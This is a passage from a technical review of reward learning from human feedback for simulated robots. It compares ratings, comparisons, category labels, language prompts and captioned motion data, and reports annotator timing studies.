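These descriptions are sets of numbers, not language. For a robot like the walker, one would consist of 17 numbers for the average state, six for the average action, and the exact average reward, such as 1.83. The 10,000 segments contain up to 500,000 steps, so a typical cluster has about 50 steps, and no annotator could supply their exact average reward by watching a video.

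This format has three advantages over rating a segment. It gives an exact number, it applies to effectively a single step, and the clusters cover the whole dataset. The exact number is probably not the main advantage, because descriptive preferences, which convey at most 1 bit each, also did well.

The focus on a single step may matter more, because the reward model doesn't have to infer which part of a segment led to the answer. In a preliminary experiment on HalfCheetah, a running robot, Metz and colleagues gave every type of feedback on single steps. When they averaged several reward models trained on the same type of feedback, agents trained on comparisons or descriptions did as well as agents trained on the true reward. The experiment covered only one task with four runs, but it suggests that much of the gap comes from segment length.

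The strong results are therefore evidence that precise feedback on individual steps works, if anyone can provide it. They provide almost no evidence about sentences such as "it drags a foot", because someone must first connect these to the right states.

### Matching the true reward is not enough

On the walking, running and swimming robots, most of the learned rewards correlated highly with the true reward, except those learned from demonstrations and corrections, which depend on an expert agent's behavior. But across the tasks, rewards that correlated better with the true reward did not reliably produce better agents. Agents came close to expert performance on Humanoid, where correlations were low, but fell short of it on Ant, where they were high.

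Kharyal and colleagues found a similar mismatch on a running task. Their learned reward matched the true reward's ranking of trajectories less closely than the rewards from three comparison methods did, scoring 0.60 against 0.81 to 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement. Yet their agent earned about 750 points, while the best of the other three earned about 500.

One reason is that quite different rewards can favour the same behaviour. A reward that only recognises expert-like movement may be enough to train a good runner. Conversely, a reward can be accurate on the test data but wrong about the new states an agent seeks out. Correlation also ignores a constant added to the reward at every step, although that constant can determine whether a robot gets more reward by keeping going or by falling over.

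In the *RoboReward* simulations, more accurate reward models tended to produce more successful robots. Accuracy may be a better guide when some of the models are very inaccurate, but researchers can't reliably choose between two fairly accurate reward models without training an agent on each.

Metz and colleagues also tried averaging the rewards from all six feedback types, after putting them on a common scale. On HalfCheetah, this matched the best single type. On Walker2D, it did no better than the average single type, and sometimes worse. Giving less weight to uncertain models did not solve the problem. In the preliminary HalfCheetah experiment, every pair of types that excluded corrections beat both of its members, so adding a poor source can hurt performance more than its extra information helps.

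### More rating classes can help or hurt

White and colleagues tested their rating method on two of the *B-Pref* tasks, using an annotator that made no mistakes. The annotator gave 1,000 answers for a two-legged walker and 2,000 for the four-legged robot. They ran each setting ten times. To create $n$ classes, they divided the largest possible range of segment rewards into $n$ equal intervals.

For the walker, performance improved with more classes, and five or six classes beat comparisons. For the four-legged robot, two or three classes beat comparisons, but adding more made the results worse. The researchers suggest that their choice of intervals may be the cause. Equal intervals can leave some classes unused, because an untrained robot's segments may all fall into the lowest ones.

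But wasted classes alone cannot explain why six would be worse than two or three. The boundaries between six equal classes include all those between two or three equal classes, so a six-class rating contains at least as much information if the annotator makes no errors.

The loss function suggests another explanation. If no segment has received a particular rating, the method gives that class an interval of zero width but still assigns it some probability. Suppose the annotator has used only the lowest three of six classes, with boundaries at 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and $k = 30$. The segment with the highest predicted return has a normalised return of 1. The formula gives its actual class a probability of only 0.25, because the intervals of the three unused classes all lie at 1 and each of those classes gets the same probability as the actual one. With only three classes available, the probability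 would be 0.999.

Training would then tend to lower the predicted return of the best behaviour so far, the opposite of what the annotator wants. White and colleagues did not test this mechanism, and it doesn't explain why the walker benefited from more classes. They recognise, though, that very unequal numbers of ratings in each class can harm learning.

### Testing the ranking loss

Kharyal and colleagues use their ranking loss, which needs no class boundaries, in a method called R4. Their best-controlled experiment changed only the loss. They gave simulated ratings to a fixed set of trajectories, with equal numbers in each class, and trained five agents with each loss. On HalfCheetah, the average final return was 3,638 with the ranking loss and 1,746 with White and colleagues' loss. On Reacher, where a robot arm must reach a target and returns are negative, the figures were −19.9 and −39.1.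 On a double-pendulum balancing task, they were 9,212 and 8,486. Only the Reacher difference in final return was statistically significant, but agents learned significantly faster with the ranking loss on the other two tasks.

They then collected feedback during training on six tasks, again with five runs per method. The table gives average final returns out of a possible 1,000. The last column shows the best of three comparison methods for each task.

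| Task | R4 (ratings) | White and colleagues (ratings) | Best comparison method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking | 737 | 77 | 627 |
| Walker, standing | 594 | 239 | 293 |
| Cheetah, running | 748 | 111 | 502 |
| Four-legged robot, walking | 501 | 438 | 142 |
| Four-legged robot, running | 451 | 467 | 215 |
| Humanoid, standing | 537 | 5 | 30 |

R4 had no significant advantage over White and colleagues' method on the four-legged robot. The paper reports that R4 learned significantly faster than all four rivals on three tasks, but in its table of learning speeds, R4 meets the stated threshold for significance against all four only on the humanoid. The overall pattern favours R4, though five runs leave considerable uncertainty.

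R4 also differed in more than its loss. It collected more feedback early in training and used its own method for choosing segments, although removing both features made little difference on two of the three tasks tested. It also used flexible classes. For the walking task, the simulated annotator began with 16 classes, seven of which covered returns below 80 out of 1,000, and merged them into ten after the first 40 answers. The narrow classes for low returns capture small improvements that equal intervals would miss, but a human annotator would have to distinguish a stumble worth 15 points from one worth 25.

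The rating and comparison methods had the same budget of answers, even though each comparison required two clips. White and colleagues' method did poorly on the walker, whereas in their own experiment ratings beat comparisons. A format's apparent advantage can evidently depend on how it is implemented.

R4 was also robust to a large amount of noise. On the pendulum task, it performed about as well with 80% of the ratings moved to a neighbouring class as White and colleagues' method did with 10% moved. Upward and downward errors were equally likely, so they mostly cancelled out, and the ranking loss should still recover the right order under this kind of noise. Ratings from an annotator who gradually becomes stricter would be a harder test.

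### One reward from four kinds of feedback

Instead of averaging separate reward models, Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, fit one reward to comparisons, ratings, demonstrations and stops. A stop is the moment at which an annotator interrupts the agent, and it becomes more probable as bad actions accumulate. For each state and action, a network predicts a normal distribution over possible rewards, so the model also represents its own uncertainty. Training maximises

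$$\sum_m \mathbb{E}_{r \sim q}\big[\log P_m(D_m \mid r)\big] - \lambda_1\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) + \lambda_2\,T$$

Here $D_m$ is all the feedback of type $m$, and $q$ is the predicted distribution over rewards. The first term favours rewards that make the feedback probable. The second term keeps $q$ close to a standard normal distribution $p$ unless the feedback justifies a change. The third term, $T$, keeps the rewards consistent with another network's estimates of future return, which the formulas for demonstrations and stops require.

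For ratings, the model learns a boundary $\psi_k$ at the top of each class $k$ and calculates

$$P(k \mid R) = F(\psi_k - R) - F(\psi_{k-1} - R), \qquad F(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

With boundaries at −1 and 1, a segment with a total reward of 0 has a 46% chance of being called neutral, and one with a total of 2 has a 73% chance of being called good.

This means researchers don't have to choose how much each type of feedback should count, but they still have to estimate how reliable each type is. In the main experiments, the simulated annotators made the kinds of errors that the model assumed.

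Baur and colleagues tested the method on three small grid worlds and three standard control tasks. A score of 0 matches random behaviour and 100 matches training on the true reward. Agents trained with all four types of feedback scored between 93.5 and 100 on every task. However, combining the types also added their amounts together, so on the grids the combined model had 385 pieces of feedback, compared with 64 for comparisons or ratings alone. A second experiment held the total at 64.

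| Grid world | 64 comparisons | 64 ratings | 64 answers of four types | 385 answers of four types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff | 59.0 | 61.6 | 61.9 | 100.0 |
| Sparse reward | 70.0 | 64.7 | 52.9 | 100.0 |
| Trap | 74.5 | 59.2 | 46.3 | 95.3 |

Much of the original improvement on the grids therefore came from having more feedback. Combining just demonstrations and ratings worked better on two of the grids, with scores of 99.1 and 88.2. On the control tasks, the full combination remained among the best options with the same total amount of feedback. These numbers are rough, because learning from 64 ratings gave a score of 61.6 on the cliff grid in this experiment but 41.1 in the first, after separate tuning.

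Fitting one reward jointly worked much better than averaging separate models. The joint method scored 100 on the cliff grid and 93.5 on a spacecraft landing task, compared with 54.9 and 59.9 for averaging.

The researchers also made one type of feedback much less reliable than the model assumed. How well the other types compensated depended on which type was unreliable. On the grids, the combined model kept at least 90% of its performance when the unreliable type was comparisons, ratings or stops, but only 38% to 77% when it was demonstrations.

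### How real annotators differ

With simulated annotators, a researcher can change the feedback format while keeping the task, the agent and the goal the same, and measure how much the agent learns per answer. The researcher can also make a chosen kind of error more common and measure how learning changes. But the researcher has to assume how large the errors are. Shah and colleagues' analysis depends on how much more accurately people compare than score, which can't be measured using a program that calculates both answers from the same total.

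Experiments with simulated annotators also cannot measure how long a person takes to answer. Baur and colleagues count a demonstration and a rating as one answer each in their fixed budget, although a person might need minutes for a demonstration and seconds for a rating. They also used the true reward to tune the method and to divide the budget among the feedback types, but a team working with real annotators would not have that reward to tune against.

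The simulated errors in these studies are also simpler than those of human annotators, who can get tired, shift their standards or misunderstand the goal. In *Uni-RLHF* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024), crowd workers judged clips of a simulated car turning left. Seeing five worked examples made them considerably more accurate, and filtering out unreliable labels raised agreement with experts to 98%.

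Yuan and colleagues collected comparisons from about 100 workers and tested them against simulated ones. In the video game Breakout, agents trained on human comparisons scored 33.5, and those trained on simulated comparisons scored 3.0. On Qbert, the scores were 11,302 and 8,171, while scores differed little on three other games. Across three driving tasks, the average success rate was 71% with human comparisons and 63% with simulated ones. On robot tasks, the results varied with the learning algorithm and the type of reward model, and simulated comparisons sometimes led to much better results. The researchers suggest that people notice useful details that the hand-written reward omits, so experiments with simulated annotators can underestimate what people contribute.

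Ratings vary more from person to person. When Kharyal and colleagues let eight participants choose their own scales, they used between 4 and 12 classes, and some gave a particular rating to only one clip. They often gave different ratings to clips with similar returns. A simulated annotator that made no errors would do this only near a class boundary. R4 still outperformed White and colleagues' method on these ratings, and on Reacher it did only slightly worse than with simulated ones. But the participants had read guidance on what good behaviour looked like and could skip clips they were unsure about.

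## Experiments on large and varied sets of skills

Most tests of human feedback train one behaviour at a time. A robot that can run, jump and balance on request must learn many, and its designers may not know in advance which ones it is physically capable of. In skill discovery, the agent finds behaviours without a task reward, and human feedback can then steer it towards the ones people want.

### How an agent discovers skills

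At the start of each episode, the algorithm draws a random value of the skill variable $z$ and keeps it fixed until the episode ends. An early method, DIAYN, rewards the agent when a second network can predict $z$ from the states the agent visits. *Language Guided Skill Discovery* (Rho, Li and colleagues, 2024) explains that the network easily detects minor numerical differences, and that once it predicts $z$ perfectly, the agent earns nothing more by making its skills more distinct. For example, a walker could earn the full reward by holding a hundred slightly different poses.

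Later methods reward distance. A network $\phi$ assigns every state a point on a map, and the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ is

$$r_{\text{div}} = \big(\phi(s') - \phi(s)\big) \cdot z$$

Suppose the map has two dimensions and a step moves the agent's point by (0.5, 0.2). The step earns 0.5 if $z$ is (1, 0) and 0.2 if $z$ is (0, 1), so each skill earns the most when the point moves as far as possible in that skill's direction. The map cannot stretch without limit, because the distance between two points must not exceed a chosen measure of how much the states differ. That measure determines what counts as variety. A method called LSD uses the ordinary distance between the lists of numbers that describe the two states, and METRA uses the number of steps needed to get from one state to the other.

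None of this takes account of what people want. In a simulated circular room with four hazardous patches, skills trained with LSD covered the whole room, including the hazardous patches.

### One reward, many versions of one behaviour

In *Controlled Diversity with Preference*, Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2023) used comparisons to confine skill discovery to part of the state space. They fitted an ordinary reward model, rescaled its output to between 0 and 1, and let the skills spread out only among states that scored above a threshold. In a flat room where the simulated annotator preferred states near the top right corner, all the skills led towards that corner. On a running robot called the half-cheetah, the annotator preferred moving backwards, and the agent learned to do so at various speeds. The speeds varied most with the threshold at 0.5, and less when it was much higher or lower.

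The agent did what the annotator asked, but an annotator who also wanted backflips would have had no way to ask for both. Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2025), in *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery*, instead added the two rewards together:

$$r = r_{\text{div}} + \alpha\, r_{\text{pref}}$$

Here $r_{\text{pref}}$ is the reward learned from comparisons, and $\alpha$ was usually 0.2. Suppose $r_{\text{pref}}$ is 1 per step for running and 0.4 for flipping. A skill that switches from running to flipping loses $0.2 \times 0.6 = 0.12$ per step, so switching increases the total reward only if it raises the diversity reward by more than 0.12 per step. Running at a different speed may be distinctive enough and lose less reward. If the annotator calls running and flipping a tie, the loss disappears, but nothing particularly encourages the agent to flip.

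A single learned reward can also increase the variety of skills. In one set of experiments, the simulated annotator preferred trajectories that pushed a box far from its starting point. All five simulated robots then moved the box over more of the room than they did with LSD alone. The comparisons led the agent to interact with an object it had rarely interacted with before, and a box can be pushed in many directions.

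In the circular room, the researchers trained a controller to reach random goals by choosing among the finished skills. It reached 98.5% of the goals with an average hazard cost of 6.7, while LSD skills reached 99.5% with an average hazard cost of 12.0. Another method, which maximised the learned reward first and added variety afterwards, had a hazard cost of 3.9 but reached only 69% of the goals. With 40 comparisons, the 2025 method avoided hazards no better than LSD.

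The researchers also made 1,400 comparisons themselves in one hour, about 2.6 seconds each. They compared still images of the agent's path, which they found quicker to judge. They did this before the training run and fitted a reward model to their comparisons. The model then answered the agent's queries in their place. The resulting skills were similar to those trained with the simulated annotator, though the results were noisier.

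### Labels against comparisons, from 2 to 16 categories

Hussonnois and colleagues (2026) replaced comparisons with category labels. They divided the skills equally among the wanted categories and rewarded each skill for resembling its assigned category. To test how this scales, they marked out 2, 4, 8, 12 or 16 sectors of the circular room, and the simulated annotator named the sector or answered "irrelevant". For comparison, they extended their 2025 method to several categories. Both methods received 1,400 answers and ran five times in each setting.

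The researchers then sampled 1,000 skills and measured *precision*, the share of the skills that belonged to a wanted category, and *recall*, how much of the wanted categories the skills covered. An agent that sent every skill to the same one of 16 sectors could have perfect precision, but its recall would be at most one sixteenth. Labels did better than comparisons on these measures when there were many categories. With four or more sectors, the comparison method became much worse at covering all of them, while the skills learned from labels covered them fairly evenly.

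Such a gap is roughly what one would expect from their Proposition 1. If half of all segments were irrelevant and the researchers picked segments at random, 1,400 labels would include about 44 for each of 16 sectors. Of the same number of comparisons, only about five per sector would pair a segment from that sector with one from elsewhere, even counting both orders.

But this test suits labels well. The hidden reward is 1 inside the sector and 0 outside, so a label conveys everything the annotator cares about. Comparing two segments that both stay inside the sector provides no information, because both earn the same reward.

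Walking and running can vary more in quality. The researchers simulated a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot, a cheetah and a one-legged hopper. Each robot had four desired categories, which were also its test tasks. After two million steps of skill discovery, the researchers tested each agent with a randomly chosen skill, with the best of several sampled skills, and with that best skill after 96,000 more steps of training on the true task reward.

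They reported the probability that a run of their method would beat a run of another method on a randomly chosen task. This probability was significantly above one half in all three tests against methods without human feedback, but only after the extra training against comparisons. In the other two tests against comparisons, the average still favoured labels, but the uncertainty was too large to rule out a tie. The advantage of labels is therefore much less certain with four categories and real differences in quality than it was with 16 sectors.

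After the extra training, their method's lead over the others was especially clear on the harder tasks, such as making the four-legged robot run or the hopper hop backwards. The labels may have given the agent a better starting point, but the final tuning used the true task reward, so it is unclear how much of the lead came from the labels.

The researchers also reduced the number of labels from 1,400 to 400, 100 and 40. Randomly chosen skills got worse with fewer labels, but even with 40 they beat those from ComSD, the method without human feedback on which the system was built. This is encouraging because 40 labels is at most ten per category, but it doesn't show that 40 labels would beat 40 comparisons on these robots.

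Performance fell when 10% of the labels were wrong, and when more than half were wrong, skills were significantly worse before the extra training. Labels can still be useful with this many random errors because, with five possible answers and errors spread evenly over the four wrong ones, the right answer remains the most common until 80% of labels are wrong. Systematic errors are more harmful. If an annotator calls every fast walk a run, more labels only make the predictor more confident in the mistake.

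### Labels from people

The researchers repeated the four-sector experiment with themselves as annotators. They gave 400 labels in roughly 20 minutes, split into 12 sessions of about a minute and a half. Each label took about three seconds, close to the 2.6 seconds per comparison in their 2025 work, although the tasks differed. As before, they judged a still image of each path.

The human labels disagreed with the simulated annotator's 30% of the time. Part of this came from randomness in the simulated annotator. According to the paper, the more important cause was that people often accepted paths that ended just outside a sector, while the simulated annotator rejected them. The skills trained on human labels looked much like those trained on simulated labels.

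This is useful evidence that the method can tolerate disagreement, but the annotators had an easy task. They knew the method, and there were only four categories, each a region on a picture. Deciding whether a hopper's lurch counts as a hop would be harder and would probably require a video.

### Spreading a few ratings over many states

In *COLLIE*, Luan, Mu and colleagues (2026) instead ask an annotator to rate a segment as good, neutral or bad, and assume that the rating applies to all of its states. Most of their experiments used 40 segments of 20 steps, which gives 800 labelled states. The agent visits millions of other states, so the method has to extend the ratings to those too.

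It does this with the map that METRA learns from unlabelled experience. Successive states must lie close together on this map, so two states are far apart only if it takes many steps to get from one to the other. A standing robot and a fallen one at the same spot may differ by only a few joint angles, but the map can place them far apart because recovering from a fall takes time. The method assumes that states close together on the map are about equally desirable.

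For any state, the algorithm finds the distances $d_0$, $d_1$ and $d_2$ to the nearest bad, neutral and good states on the map. It then calculates a weight between 0 and 2:

$$w(s) = \frac{e^{-d_1} + 2e^{-d_2}}{e^{-d_0} + e^{-d_1} + e^{-d_2}}$$

If the distances to bad, neutral and good are 3, 2 and 0.5, the weight is about 1.70, and if they are 0.5, 2 and 3, it is about 0.30. The algorithm multiplies the diversity reward by this weight, so the same movement receives nearly six times as much reward near the good state as near the bad one. The algorithm needs no separate reward model, which might overfit to 40 ratings.

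Multiplication also keeps the rating from conflicting with the diversity reward. A robot that stands still in a good area gets no reward, because its diversity reward is zero. When Luan and colleagues added the weight to the diversity reward instead of multiplying them, the score on a task with four holes to avoid fell from 1,149 to 354.

These scores add a point for each safe square of floor that the skills visited and subtract a point for each unsafe one. The table compares the method with METRA, which gets no feedback, and with a version of DoDont, which trains a classifier on examples collected during training. The last column shows scores with a hand-written weight in place of the ratings. The first three tasks use a four-legged robot called Ant.

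| Task | METRA | DoDont | COLLIE | Hand-written weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the northern sector | −1,426 | 1,307 | 1,333 | 1,381 |
| Stay within a circle | −1,247 | −428 | 362 | 621 |
| Avoid four holes | 1,179 | 1,132 | 1,149 | 1,296 |
| Half-cheetah: stay on the right | −8 | 83 | 102 | 98 |

The circle is the clearest success. On the task with holes, METRA, which used no feedback, scored slightly higher than COLLIE because it covered more ground, but only 75% of the squares it visited were safe, compared with 91% for COLLIE. Neither COLLIE nor the hand-written weight produced skills that explored behind the holes. A skill gets the most reward by passing a hole and continuing in its own direction, so turning in behind the hole would lower its reward.

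With only ten ratings, the average score in the northern sector fell to 801, but it varied greatly between runs. Random labels in a band one unit wide around the safety boundary lowered the northern-sector average to 1,084, while the circle score barely changed. This is a narrow form of noise, since the circle has a radius of 20 units. In five runs with human ratings of two-dimensional paths, the average circle score was 361, compared with 362 for the simulated annotator, but drawings of routes are easier to judge than styles of movement.

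Luan and colleagues chose ratings because people often can't tell which of two similar segments is better. They argue that this problem gets worse when feedback is scarce and the agent is preparing for many possible tasks. This is plausible, since an annotator who wants both a safe path north and a safe path east has no reason to prefer either. But their experiments didn't include a comparison-based method, so the case against comparisons here relies on earlier studies.

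The paper also proves that, if the weight is used as a classifier, its error rate is at most about twice the lowest possible rate. If the best possible classifier is wrong 10% of the time, this one is wrong at most 18.5% of the time. The guarantee holds only as the number of labels goes to infinity, so it gives little assurance for 40 labels. COLLIE's labels also don't record what kind of behaviour a segment shows, so the method can keep a robot out of a hole but can't ensure that some of the robot's skills are jumps.

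### Irrelevant segments and rare categories

Category labels can ensure this only if the annotator sees some jumps. When Hussonnois and colleagues picked segments at random, more than half of the labels were "irrelevant" for every robot. Only 15% of the labels named a wanted behaviour for the four-legged robot, and 2% for the hopper. At 2%, 1,400 labels include 28 useful examples, or seven per category.

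Their remedy, *active sampling*, uses the predictor trained on earlier labels to select segments that probably show wanted behaviour. This raised the share of wanted segments to more than 50% for every robot and to 79% for the walker. At that rate, the hopper's annotator would supply at least 700 wanted examples. But the first batch of 140 segments is chosen before the predictor has been trained, so at the random rate the hopper's would include about three wanted ones.

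A high useful share isn't enough if most of the labels fall in one category. The researchers therefore measured balance with Jain's index. For $n$ categories with $x_1, \dots, x_n$ labels, it is

$$J = \frac{\left(\sum_i x_i\right)^2}{n \sum_i x_i^2}$$

The index is 1 when four categories have 175 labels each, and 0.27, close to its minimum of 0.25, when one has 670 and the others have ten each. Active sampling also divides the questions evenly among the predicted categories, which produced much better balance than random sampling and improved the trained skills. The researchers also tried running skills from neglected categories more often, but this made little difference, perhaps because the questions were already balanced.

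Active sampling can still miss wanted behaviour that the predictor wrongly classes as irrelevant. COLLIE instead selects segments that are far from everything already labelled. On the circle task, this scored 330, compared with 41 for random selection and −80 for asking about the states whose rating was most uncertain. Asking about uncertain states refines the boundaries between known regions but can leave other regions unlabelled. A system for category labels could divide its queries between probable examples and unfamiliar segments, though neither paper tests this.

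### What the label leaves out

A label such as "running" doesn't show how well the agent ran. Hussonnois and colleagues' simulated annotator marks weaker runs irrelevant more often, but only below a reward threshold. If the threshold is half the maximum reward, the annotator always gives a mediocre run and a perfect one the same label. This may be one reason labels did not clearly beat comparisons before the extra training. One remedy would be to collect labels until the agent has several kinds of behaviour, then ask for ratings or comparisons within each kind. Each category would then need its own quality judgements, so labels would save less annotation effort.

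Behaviours can also overlap. Suppose the simulated annotator gives a running jump a 90% chance of counting as running and an 80% chance of counting as jumping. It considers only the likelier category, so it answers "running" 90% of the time and "irrelevant" otherwise, but never "jumping". The reward has a related problem, because the category probabilities must add up to 1. If the predictor divides its probability equally between running and jumping, the reward is $\log 0.5 \approx -0.69$ whichever category the skill belongs to. A plain run or jump would get a reward close to zero, so the agent learns to avoid the combination. Annotators could instead answer yes or no for every category, but that takes more judgements per segment.

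The list of categories also has to exist before training, because the skill variable has one position per category and the method assumes that the number of categories stays the same. The annotation interface did let people name new categories, up to a preset maximum. An annotator who notices an unexpected backflip can therefore add a category for it, but earlier backflips may already be labeled "irrelevant", and someone would have to find and relabel them. The researchers leave the problem of lists that change to future work.

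### Does naming stay easy?

A longer list may also slow people down, though Hussonnois and colleagues argue that labelling stays efficient however many kinds of behaviour there are. They cite the psychologist Eleanor Rosch's work on categorisation. People readily sort what they see into "basic-level" categories, such as "chair", which are more informative than "furniture" and easier to apply than "kitchen chair".

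Their experiments don't test this inference. The simulated annotator chooses among 16 categories but answers instantly, and the human annotators had only four categories. Recognising a run is also different from finding "running" in a menu of 16 options, some of which may be similar. The paper's examples of basic-level categories include both "kicking the ball" and "goal-kicking", and the second is a kind of the first. Lists for robots are likely to contain many closely related pairs, because a designer may want to distinguish a trot from a gallop.

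Labels could take much longer to give than comparisons and still require less total time. With 16 equally common categories, half of all segments irrelevant and random selection, labels need about 640 answers and comparisons need 5,300, so each label would have to take more than eight times as long as a comparison to lose the advantage. With four categories, a little over twice as long would be enough. Errors are a more serious concern than speed, since confusing similar categories is a systematic mistake.

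### Describing the kind of variety one wants

A person could describe which differences matter instead of listing behaviours. Rho and colleagues do this by changing how the map measures distance. A hand-written program turns each state into a sentence. A language model, GPT-4 Turbo, then describes the state as the user's prompt directs, and another model turns that description into a list of numbers. The distance between two successive states is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their lists. If the description stays the same, the distance is zero and the agent gets no reward for the step.

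In one experiment, a robot arm started far from a cube on a table. The language model was prompted to describe the distance between the arm and the cube and, once the cube had moved, how far it had travelled. Waving the arm didn't change the description, so the agent learned to approach the cube and push it. Across 200 random skills, the cube moved 0.5 metres on average, five times as far as with the best of five methods that didn't use language.

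This needed no labels, but the comparison is uneven. The two-stage prompt specified what the agent should approach and what it should move, while the rival methods had to treat every number in the state as equally important. Rho and colleagues also set out to increase the variety of meanings, but they measured where the cube went, and pushing a cube in 20 directions, though useful, is still one kind of behaviour. Their descriptions cover single states, so a run and a series of hops could look alike if they passed through similar positions. They suggest describing whole trajectories in future work.

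Prompts were better at setting limits. With a prompt to distinguish only locations in one half of the plane, the Ant robot stayed almost entirely in that half. The arm also pushed the cube mostly into the requested half of the table, though it didn't reach all of that half. The researchers trained another network to choose a skill based on a sentence, so a user could request a position for the cube without specifying the arm's posture.

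*Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models* (2025) is closer to COLLIE. Pretrained models score each state against descriptions of wanted and unwanted behaviour, and the score multiplies the skill reward. The method replaces the 40 human ratings with a sentence or two, but it depends on the models recognising the behaviour.

### Captioned motion libraries

Animators already have large collections of recorded human movement, and many recordings come with captions. Juravsky, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *PADL*, turned such a library into rewards for a simulated human character. They first trained a network to give each recording and its caption similar lists of numbers, which serve as the skill variable $z$. They then trained a second network, the *discriminator*, to judge whether a small movement from $s$ to $s'$ came from the recording that belongs to $z$. If $D$ is the probability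 it assigns, the reward is

$$r_{\text{skill}} = -\log\big(1 - D(s, s', z)\big)$$

A movement with a probability of 0.9 earns a reward of 2.30, and one with a probability of 0.1 earns 0.11. The discriminator's negative examples include both the character's own attempts and movements from other recordings. Without the other recordings, a realistic walk might earn a reward under the caption "jump and swing sword down".

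Captions avoid several weaknesses of category labels. A caption can name two actions at once, and the recording shows how to do them well. But a caption describes a demonstration rather than judging what the agent did, so somebody with a body similar to the agent's must perform the behaviour first, which makes captions unhelpful for agents such as a one-legged hopper.

The first system learned from only about nine minutes of recordings. *SuperPADL* (Juravsky, Guo and colleagues, 2024) trained one policy on more than 5,000 recordings, or 8.5 hours. The paper reported that existing reinforcement learning methods didn't scale beyond several hundred motions, even when every motion had a caption and a recording. Feedback that is easy to collect is therefore not enough for a very large set of skills, because the training method limits how many a policy can learn.

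They got round this by using less reinforcement learning as the number of motions grew. They first trained a separate expert to imitate each recording. They then trained a policy for each group of 20 motions, using both reinforcement learning and imitation of the experts. A final policy, which takes text as input, learned only by imitating the group policies. The experts failed on about 5% of the recordings, including those of people climbing stairs or sitting on chairs that the simulator didn't contain. They also failed at crawling, because the simulator restarted whenever any body part except the feet touched the ground.

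### Building rewards from labelled properties

Another way to cover behaviours that aren't on a fixed list is to label the properties that make them up. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (Li, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) uses *propositions*, properties that are either true or false of a state. For the walker, these might be "moving forward", "both feet off the ground" and "torso upright". A running jump makes the first two true at the same time, so it doesn't have to fit under a single label.

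The method first trains a classifier to recognise each proposition. A user then writes the task as a *reward machine*, a small diagram that specifies which conditions must become true, in what order, and what reward each step earns. The agent computes its own reward by applying the classifiers to its observations. Five propositions have 32 combinations of true and false, so there are about four billion different conditions, each accepting some combinations and rejecting the rest. Sequences of conditions add unlimited further tasks without any new labels.

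A reward that arrives only when a condition becomes true can be too rare to learn from, so the method also estimates how close each state is to making each proposition true. It takes the lower of the two estimates for "red and triangle" and the higher for "red or triangle". If the estimates are 0.8 for red and 0.3 for triangle, the value for "red and triangle" is 0.3. This is only an approximation, because an agent standing between a red circle and a blue triangle is close to something red and to a triangle, but may be far from any red triangle.

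The researchers tested this in a simple grid of coloured shapes and with a simulated robot arm that handles drawers and boxes. In the grid, the agent learned to visit a red, a green and a blue triangle in order, repeatedly. It completed 5.4 rounds on average, compared with three in the best example in its training data. The arm learned to pick up three boxes in turn, although no training example involved more than one box. It was less reliable at finding a green box that might be in a closed drawer, scoring 0.61 out of 1. Systems that learned whole tasks from the same data scored zero on all the arm tasks, as did the new method without its estimates of closeness.

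The labels were much richer than those in the skill-discovery experiments. A hand-written function marked every proposition at every step, and people steered the robot arm to produce the examples. Li and colleagues suggest that human annotators could do the marking, but didn't try it. The agent also doesn't discover a set of skills, since a user has to specify each task and the agent trains a new policy for it. The vocabulary is still fixed, so someone who wanted the walker to run quietly would first have to add "quiet" and label examples of it.

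## Experiments that timed human annotators

Few researchers have timed people giving feedback for reward learning, and their results conflict even on whether rating one item is faster than comparing two.

### Half an hour of each format

White and colleagues recruited 20 people who had never seen the simulated robots. Seven taught the half-cheetah to run, seven taught a swimming robot to swim, and six taught a one-legged hopper to do a backflip. Each person spent 30 minutes rating clips as good or bad and 30 minutes comparing pairs of clips, in random order, with a ten-minute break. The clips lasted one to two seconds.

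On average, participants gave 14.03 ratings or 8.7 comparisons a minute, which is 4.3 seconds per rating and 6.9 seconds per comparison. But each comparison involves two clips, so participants spent less time per clip when comparing (3.4 seconds) than when rating. Since a good-or-bad rating and a comparison each convey at most 1 bit, the number of answers per minute is probably a fairer measure here than the number of clips.

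Annotators spent the same amount of time on ratings as on comparisons, so the trained agents' performance directly tests which format uses that time more efficiently. Agents trained on ratings did better at swimming and about equally well at running. In the running task, a comparison took more than twice as long as a rating, so the agents had more than twice as many ratings as comparisons to learn from. The similar running results therefore suggest that a single rating taught the agent less than a single comparison did, although one very poor run also lowered the average for ratings. That run ended with a reward below −10, while most others ended above 20, and the researchers suspect that some participants misunderstood the task.

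White and colleagues also report that ratings did better among the three best participants in each task. This is weak evidence, because they picked those participants after seeing the results. One of the researchers, acting as an expert, got better agents from ratings in both tasks, with one run per format. Both formats produced a backflip, and the researchers thought the one learned from ratings looked closer to what they wanted.

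In the questionnaires, participants said comparing was more demanding and more discouraging than rating, and they felt they had done better when rating. But they liked the two formats equally. One person preferred comparisons because they were more challenging.

Two classes may not be the best choice. The same researcher rated clips of the running robot on scales of two to eight classes, with three runs per scale, and three to seven classes worked better than two or eight. White and colleagues suggest that people struggle to give each class a clear meaning when there are too many. Participants in Kharyal and colleagues' study chose their own scales and used an average of 6.2 classes for a reaching robot arm and 6.6 for the hopper, both within this range. But the 4.3 seconds per rating came from a choice between two classes, and choosing among six could well take longer.

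Kharyal and colleagues' sessions took about an hour, including instructions, practice and surveys. Participants rated 159 clips of the arm, 115 of the hopper, or both. The hopper clips ran for up to 200 steps because the researchers found 50 steps too short to judge a hop. Five of the eight participants completed a workload survey, with an average score of 2.05 on a scale from 1 (low) to 7 (high). This suggests that rating is not hard work, but it doesn't show that rating is easier than making comparisons, because nobody in the study made any.

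### Scores and comparisons outside robotics

Shah and colleagues got nearly the opposite result from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. For each of seven tasks, they randomly assigned 100 people either to give a number for every item or to pick the larger of two items. To compare the two groups' errors, they converted the numbers into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive answers was larger.

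| Task | Items | Errors from scores | Errors from comparisons | Median time, scores | Median time, comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating advertising taglines | 10 | 31% | 29% | 342 s | 251 s |
| Estimating the areas of circles | 25 | 18% | 6% | 181 s | 98 s |
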